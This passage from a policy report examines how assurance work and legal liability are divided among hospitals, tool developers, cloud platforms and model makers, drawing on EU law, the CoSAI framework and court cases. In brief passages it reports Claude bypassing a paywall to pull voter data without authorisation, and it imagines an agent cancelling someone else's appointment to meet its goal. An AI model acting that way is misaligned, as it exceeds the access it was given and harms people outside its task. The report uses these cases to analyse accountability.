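Suppliers and buyers both worry about the burden of this work. People told Powell and Oswald that it could favour large companies over start-ups and further delay already slow government purchasing. The focus groups on the English health standards wanted stricter requirements for high-risk systems and more flexibility elsewhere, which would at least focus effort where a failure would do most harm.

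A shared laboratory report should cost each customer less than a separate investigation, but the developer has to pay before it knows whether customers will value the report. Spencer expected the first assessments to cost the most, because laboratories and developers would have to redo work while they learned the method. Capacity could also be a problem. *We Became One of Only Four NCSC-Certified Cyber Resilience Test Facilities*, by Infinum, which owns one of the laboratories, shows how few organisations can do the work.

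Payment can also affect what a laboratory writes. The laboratory might call a claim unsupported to sell more tests. A developer might also try several laboratories and show customers only the most favourable report. Spencer recommends standard terms for extra work and a central register of reports, with each new report citing any earlier ones on the same product.

Nobody has an obvious duty to pay for keeping a report current. Fewer developers might commission a report at all if they had to pay for a revision whenever someone found a new weakness, but customers would trust old reports less if revisions were optional. Spencer suggests agreeing fixed prices for small revisions in the original contract, so the developer at least knows what it might have to spend.

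Suppliers' secrecy is harder to solve with money. A government interviewee told Powell and Oswald that concerns about copyright and intellectual property stop suppliers from being fully open about their training data. One option is escrow, in which a trusted third party holds the secret material and lets an auditor see it on agreed conditions. Another is a warranty, a binding promise about facts the buyer can't check. The hospital might get compensation under a warranty if the developer had obtained its data unlawfully, but the warranty would not show whether the data included any letters about children.

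Buyers may also have to keep information secret. An intelligence agency may be unable to tell a supplier how it wants to use a system, in which case the supplier can't say whether its own assumptions will hold. The agency could describe a fictional task with similar data and consequences, and do its own check of the real task. A hospital rarely has this problem, since it can describe how it scans its post without revealing anything about a patient.

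If the developer still refuses to explain how it tested the system on letters about children, the hospital should record that part of the claim as unsupported. It can then run its own trial on those letters or have nurses sort them by hand.

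## Who answers when several companies share one system, and who should?

When an AI system causes harm, the organisation using it usually answers first, because that is who the injured person dealt with. From 9 December 2026, EU law will also let people claim compensation from the company that made a defective AI product, and sometimes from the maker of the model inside it. Lawyers, researchers and industry groups still disagree about how these companies should share the work of preventing harm.

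### How two parties become five

Many developers use a language model through a cloud platform, which runs the model on its own computers. Suppose the referral tool's platform processes only the first 3,000 words of any text, to save computing power, and lists this limit on a settings page. The tool's developer tested it on two-page letters, which never reached the limit. The hospital puts each patient's old letters in front of the new one. For patients with a long history, the old letters fill the 3,000 words, so the tool sorts the new letter without processing any of it.

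Each company made a fairly ordinary choice, and the fault comes from the combination of those choices. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study from Queen Mary University of London, gives three reasons why an organisation may not know about a risk in the AI it uses: a supplier may be keeping the risk confidential, a supplier may not have noticed it, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies are combined, as it does here. The hospital can't solve this problem by asking for a document, because nobody has written one.

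AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal and act through other software, involve more companies. The hospital might tell an agent to find each urgent patient the earliest possible appointment, using a booking service from a fifth company. The agent might then free a slot by cancelling someone else's appointment. In that case, the hospital set the goal, the agent chose the method and the booking service carried out what looked like a valid instruction.

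An agent can also affect organisations that never agreed to deal with it. Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, report that Anthropic said its model had pulled the data on its own. The owner of a website accessed this way may have no contract with the model's maker or its user, and so could not rely on the contract terms that help a hospital.

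### What the model's maker must tell the builder

EU law already requires companies to pass some information down this chain. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the AI Act. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, so these companies don't have to wait for the high-risk rules to get the documentation.

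ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable use policy, how it interacts with other software and the maximum size of its inputs. The referral tool's developer would therefore learn the model's limit, which might be 100,000 words, but not the platform's limit of 3,000. Article 53 places no duty on a platform that only runs somebody else's model.

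The annex does not list test results. A builder could argue that it needs them to understand the model's limitations, but the provider may also protect its trade secrets, and the article does not explain how to balance the two. The hospital has a claim to the documentation only if it builds a system itself. Otherwise, it depends on the tool's developer to pass on anything relevant.

### Models that anyone can download

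A developer may also have no way to warn the organisations that use its model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A hospital that runs such a model on its own computers may have no contract with the company that made it. The company may not know that the hospital uses the model, in which case it can't notify the hospital of a newly discovered weakness. It also can't withdraw the hospital's copy.

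Article 53 exempts many of these models from the duty to inform builders. To qualify, the maker must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. The maker must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, whose failures could affect society widely.

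A company that builds a high-risk product on an open model gets no matching exemption. The original text of the Act, in AGORA's copy, exempts free and open-source systems unless somebody puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems. The builder of a high-risk referral tool would therefore have all the duties of a provider, possibly with only a public web page to work from.

Open models have some advantages for assurance. The hospital can keep using the same version indefinitely, so nobody else can change the model after the hospital has tested it. It can also hire a specialist to examine the weights directly. These advantages are most useful to an organisation with its own engineers. A small clinic would usually be better off paying a company to test the model, watch for new weaknesses and provide support by phone.

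### The voting-answers test

A dispute before the November 2026 US midterms shows how hard it can be to tell which product was tested. Dewey Square Group, a consultancy working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

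McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in a nonprofit's test because part of the test used Claude's developer interface. Other companies' software uses this interface to send questions to Claude directly. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the ordinary web version.

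Anthropic's explanation is plausible in principle. In an account of its election safeguards, Anthropic lists changing users' prompts as a measure against misuse on its own website, but auditing customers' use of the model on its developer interface. Anthropic also explains elsewhere that Claude learns about recent events only when web search is on, so an application that left search off could give last year's deadline. But if the web version did about as badly, missing safeguards explain little of the error rate. Separate results for each interface, with search on and off, would help to settle the question.

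The explanation also matters less to a builder than to Anthropic. Suppose a local newspaper had built a voting assistant with the developer interface. Its readers would have received the answers without those safeguards, so the disputed test would have been the right one for them. The newspaper could fairly ask whether Anthropic had told it which protections to add, and Anthropic could ask whether the newspaper had tried 50 local questions before launch.

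The newspaper would also have had little time to find out. Anthropic reported that elections or voting were the subject of 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app in a one-week sample taken before mid-October (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026), and of more than 5% on Election Day (*Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

### Should each component have one accountable party?

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, wants companies to decide who is accountable before anything goes wrong. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component. The framework's main example is a customer service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection attack.

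| Layer | Who answers in the example | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Deployer | Having a plan for incidents |
| Information | Deployer | Classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot may reach |
| Application | Application developer | Guardrails, checks on inputs and controls on access to data |
| Platform | Cloud provider | Keeping customers' systems separate, to limit the damage |
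| Model | Model's maker | The model's susceptibility to the attack, and documenting known weaknesses |

CoSAI argues that without such a list, the model's maker blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the model. With it, they can ask which layer's controls failed and who must repair each one. During a leak, this helps a hospital know whom to call. The list also helps with routine work such as staff training, where CoSAI makes the deployer accountable for the result and the application developer responsible for much of the work, which is more help than the ETSI standard requires.

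The rule is hard to apply to the leak because both the application developer and the deployer have a say over which data the chatbot can reach. If the deployer approves access to the whole customer database and the developer sets it up, each can blame the other.

CoSAI also relaxes the rule for agents. It grades them from level 0, where the software only supplies information, to level 5, where it makes decisions across several fields and people review them afterwards. At the lowest levels, the deployer answers for the agent's actions; at the middle levels, the application developer does. At the top, the developer shares accountability with the company that supplies the agent software, while the deployer still answers for the limits it set. Sharing accountability may be sensible for such systems, but they are also the ones for which people most need to know who is in charge.

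The main weakness of CoSAI's method is in handling faults between components. The platform's word limit and the sorting tool both worked as designed. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) has a similar gap. It tells every provider in the chain to get an independent assessment, at least once a year, of the parts it is responsible for. Five companies could all pass without anyone having sent a long letter through the whole system. CoSAI's method could handle such faults if the companies treated "testing the complete system" as a component and named its owner. The application developer would often be the natural choice, because it selects the other parts.

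CoSAI leaves it to law and contracts to determine who pays compensation and what happens to a company that neglects its layer.

### Should responsibility follow knowledge and control?

Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI in a regulated activity, such as a bank or a hospital, because it governs the service in which the AI acts. They would also have regulators consider how each supplier contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. For the letters that the tool never read, the inquiry might go like this.

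| Company | Contribution | Knowledge | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Put old letters first | Length of its letters, but not the limit | Send the new letter alone |
| Tool's developer | Tested only short letters | Could have read the settings page | Check the length and refuse long files |
| Cloud platform | Cut off long texts | The limit, but not the hospital's letters | Return an error message |
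| Model's maker | None | None | Very little |

The table's division of responsibility is fairer than blaming the hospital for everything. It also shows two inexpensive repairs that the hospital could not have made. Keeping the hospital as the main responsible party lets a patient or regulator start with it before anyone has worked out what the platform did.

In British financial regulation, duties on a user can extend to its suppliers. The Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource IT to make sure the supplier reports serious problems, cooperates with the regulator and allows access for audits. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. The government can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators then supervise that supplier directly. The supplier of a model used inside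 most British banks might qualify, though the supplier of a referral tool would not.

The four criteria can point to different companies, and Reed and colleagues do not give a formula for weighing them. Knowledge is particularly awkward because, if regulators consider only what a company knew, it may be safer for the company not to investigate. Reed and colleagues recognise this problem in monitoring, where a firm that checks carefully creates evidence against itself, while barely checking would let it plead ignorance. Regulators could reduce the problem by asking what a competent company would have found out, which would make the developer answerable for the settings page whether or not anyone had read it.

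Microsoft funded the research, though the views are the researchers' own. A large supplier would probably prefer its customers to remain the main responsible party, so readers should judge that part of the argument by the reasons given for it.

### Should most responsibility fall on the makers of general-purpose models?

Many AI specialists would give more responsibility to the companies at the start of the chain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

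The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, including privacy loss, false information and AI-enabled weapons. For the risks they knew about, they rated seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence.

Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most of them. People affected by AI without choosing it mostly received 2 or 3. The order was almost reversed on a separate scale of vulnerability, where users and affected people received 4 or 5 for nearly every risk and developers usually received 3 or 4.

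The argument for this view is that a decision the developer makes once, at the start, affects every product built on the model. If the developer halves the success rate of an attack, thousands of hospitals, shops and newspapers benefit without doing anything. No deployer can protect so many organisations. Saeri and colleagues add that the companies most able to reduce the risks do not bear most of the harm, which economists call moral hazard, and that competition discourages each company from slowing down to take more care. Laws on liability or insurance could make developers bear more of the cost.

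The ratings are weaker evidence for how to divide everyday assurance work. The experts considered broad risks to society, and the study gave most attention to catastrophic ones. Someone who holds a model's maker primarily responsible for dangerous capabilities might still hold the hospital responsible for the order of its letters. The survey also combined who can act, who ought to act and who causes the harm into one score, so readers cannot tell from a rating of 5 which of these the expert had in mind.

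The panel was not a random sample either. Some experts nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. The experts agreed most about who was primarily responsible and less about groups in the middle, where many deployers and builders would fall. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or their interpretation. A bank is likely to deploy AI, so the funder might welcome a conclusion that puts the burden on suppliers.

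Saeri and colleagues suggest that deployers and others should add further layers of protection, but warn that when many parties share responsibility, none of them may take it.

### Who decides which risks are tolerable?

Giving developers more work may also give them more power. Singhal (2026) objects in *The Conscience Fallacy* that developers of the most advanced models already choose which risks to track, set the thresholds for action and judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and bases what is tolerable on society's current values. By that definition, a company that shows its model stays within the company's own limits has not necessarily shown that the model is safe.

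Singhal also objects to saying that a model "went rogue". A model can cause an event without being its only cause, because people chose its training data, wrote its principles, connected it to tools and gave it a goal. Anthropic's remark that Claude pulled the Georgia data on its own may be accurate in the sense that no user asked for it, but an investigator would still want to know who gave the model access to the web, what task it was doing and why nothing stopped it at the paywall. Singhal recommends that incident reports record who made such decisions.

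He considers the obvious reply that developers' frameworks do cover risks in use and assign responsibility within the company. He accepts that safeguards on the model are necessary and leaves open how well they work, but he objects to developers assessing themselves.

This objection is compatible with giving developers most of the preventive work. A model's maker could run the tests and pay for them, while a regulator decides what result is acceptable. Expertise is the harder problem. Reed and colleagues suspect that only the staff of major AI companies know enough to analyse some risks across a whole industry, and suggest that the law might require those companies to do the analysis. Singhal would want someone else to check it. Engineers can estimate how many letters the referral tool will miss, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide that eight missed patients a year is acceptable.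 The hospital's management has a financial interest too, which is a reason to involve patients and regulators in setting the limit.

### What the courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the deployer responsible. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction after travelling, but the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

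The decision does not bind other courts, and the amount was small. But it shows why having one organisation answer first helps the claimant. Moffatt did not have to find out who built the chatbot or which part of it failed. The case did not address whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier.

The Dutch data protection regulator rejected a similar excuse in a case of much greater harm. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The regulator replied that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

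A supplier may be liable for an AI system even when the companies deploying it are also responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. He said that employers using the software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that it discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it their usual task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

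In the Florida case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her son's suicide. She also sued Google, which she said had supplied technology for the app. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed product liability claims against both companies to continue, with Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so the claims did not go to trial.

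### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that go on the market or into service after that date, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. As Singhal notes, the directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers.

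An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A patient harmed by a defect in the referral tool could claim from the tool's developer. If a defect in the language model had made the tool defective, the patient could also claim from the model's maker. The model's maker would not be liable if the fault lay in how the developer had designed the tool around the model.

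Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. This differs from CoSAI's rule of one accountable party because a patient shouldn't have to understand five layers of software before claiming compensation. CoSAI's list would still be useful when the companies argue about their shares.

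The directive also addresses part of Singhal's objection. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a court can reject the developer's own threshold, but only after somebody has been hurt.

Evidence from assurance work could decide such a case. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A developer that kept its test results and list of assumptions could disclose them, though it would have to explain any failure to test long letters.

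The rules leave several of this report's examples uncovered:

- **Lost money alone.** The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Moffatt's fare would not count, and neither would a late benefit payment.
- **Discrimination.** A job applicant whom the software rejected unfairly needs equality law instead.
- **The deployer.** A hospital that only uses the tool is not its manufacturer, although a patient may be able to sue it for negligence under national law. A hospital that substantially modifies the tool can become liable as a manufacturer, much as it can become a provider under Article 25 of the AI Act.
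- **Free software.** The directive excludes free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells must answer for the resulting defects.

The last rule gives the referral tool's developer a strong reason to test an open model thoroughly, because the developer may have to pay the whole bill itself.

### Should the duty fall on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply?

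Economists offer a different way to choose who should answer. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to charge the cost of an accident to the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm.

Hidden text in a letter could make an AI tool leak personal records. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 products run on the same model, each product has 40 customers, and leaks cost an average of £10,000 per customer a year, or £400 million in total. The model's maker could halve that loss by spending £2 million on training. Alternatively, each product's developer could prevent 90% of its customers' losses by spending £60,000 on stricter access controls, or each customer could prevent all of its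 own losses by spending £5,000 to disconnect its records.

| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £400 million | £400 million |
| Model's maker | £2 million | £200 million | £202 million |
| All customers | £200 million | £0 | £200 million |
| All product developers | £60 million | £40 million | £100 million |
| Model's maker and all developers | £62 million | £20 million | £82 million |

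If the law had to choose one group, it should choose the product developers. The model's maker has the cheapest precaution, but that precaution leaves half the harm, so "cheapest" has to mean the lowest total cost of precautions and remaining harm. The best result comes when the maker and the developers both act, and looking only for the single cheapest preventer would miss it.

Contracts could in theory solve this problem. If the developers had to pay for all the leaks, the better model would save each of them £20,000 a year, and each developer's share of the training cost would be only £2,000. But 1,000 companies would have to agree, and each might wait for the others to pay. It may be simpler to place a separate duty on the model's maker.

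The answer also depends on how many customers the developer has. A developer with one customer would spend £60,000 to prevent £9,000 of losses, while that customer could prevent £10,000 of losses for £5,000. A law that always put the duty on the developer would waste money here, and one that always put it on the deployer would waste money on the other products.

Courts and lawmakers rarely have figures like these. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed an easier test, which is to identify who is in the best position to compare the costs of accidents and prevention and act on the result. This resembles the EU lawmakers' argument that deployers are "best placed" to understand how they use a system. But in a long chain, the hospital knows what a leak would cost and the developer knows what a repair would cost, so neither can make the comparison alone.

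The calculation leaves out harms that are hard to price, such as lost privacy. It also leaves out the accuracy the tool loses when a customer disconnects its records.

The company that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost may be unable to pay for it. If a five-person software company has £100,000 in the bank, a £5 million loss would bankrupt it just as a £100,000 loss would, so it has little financial reason to take more care to prevent the larger one. An injured patient could win in court and receive almost nothing. Lawmakers could require such a company to carry insurance, which would give the insurer its own reason to ask about the tests.
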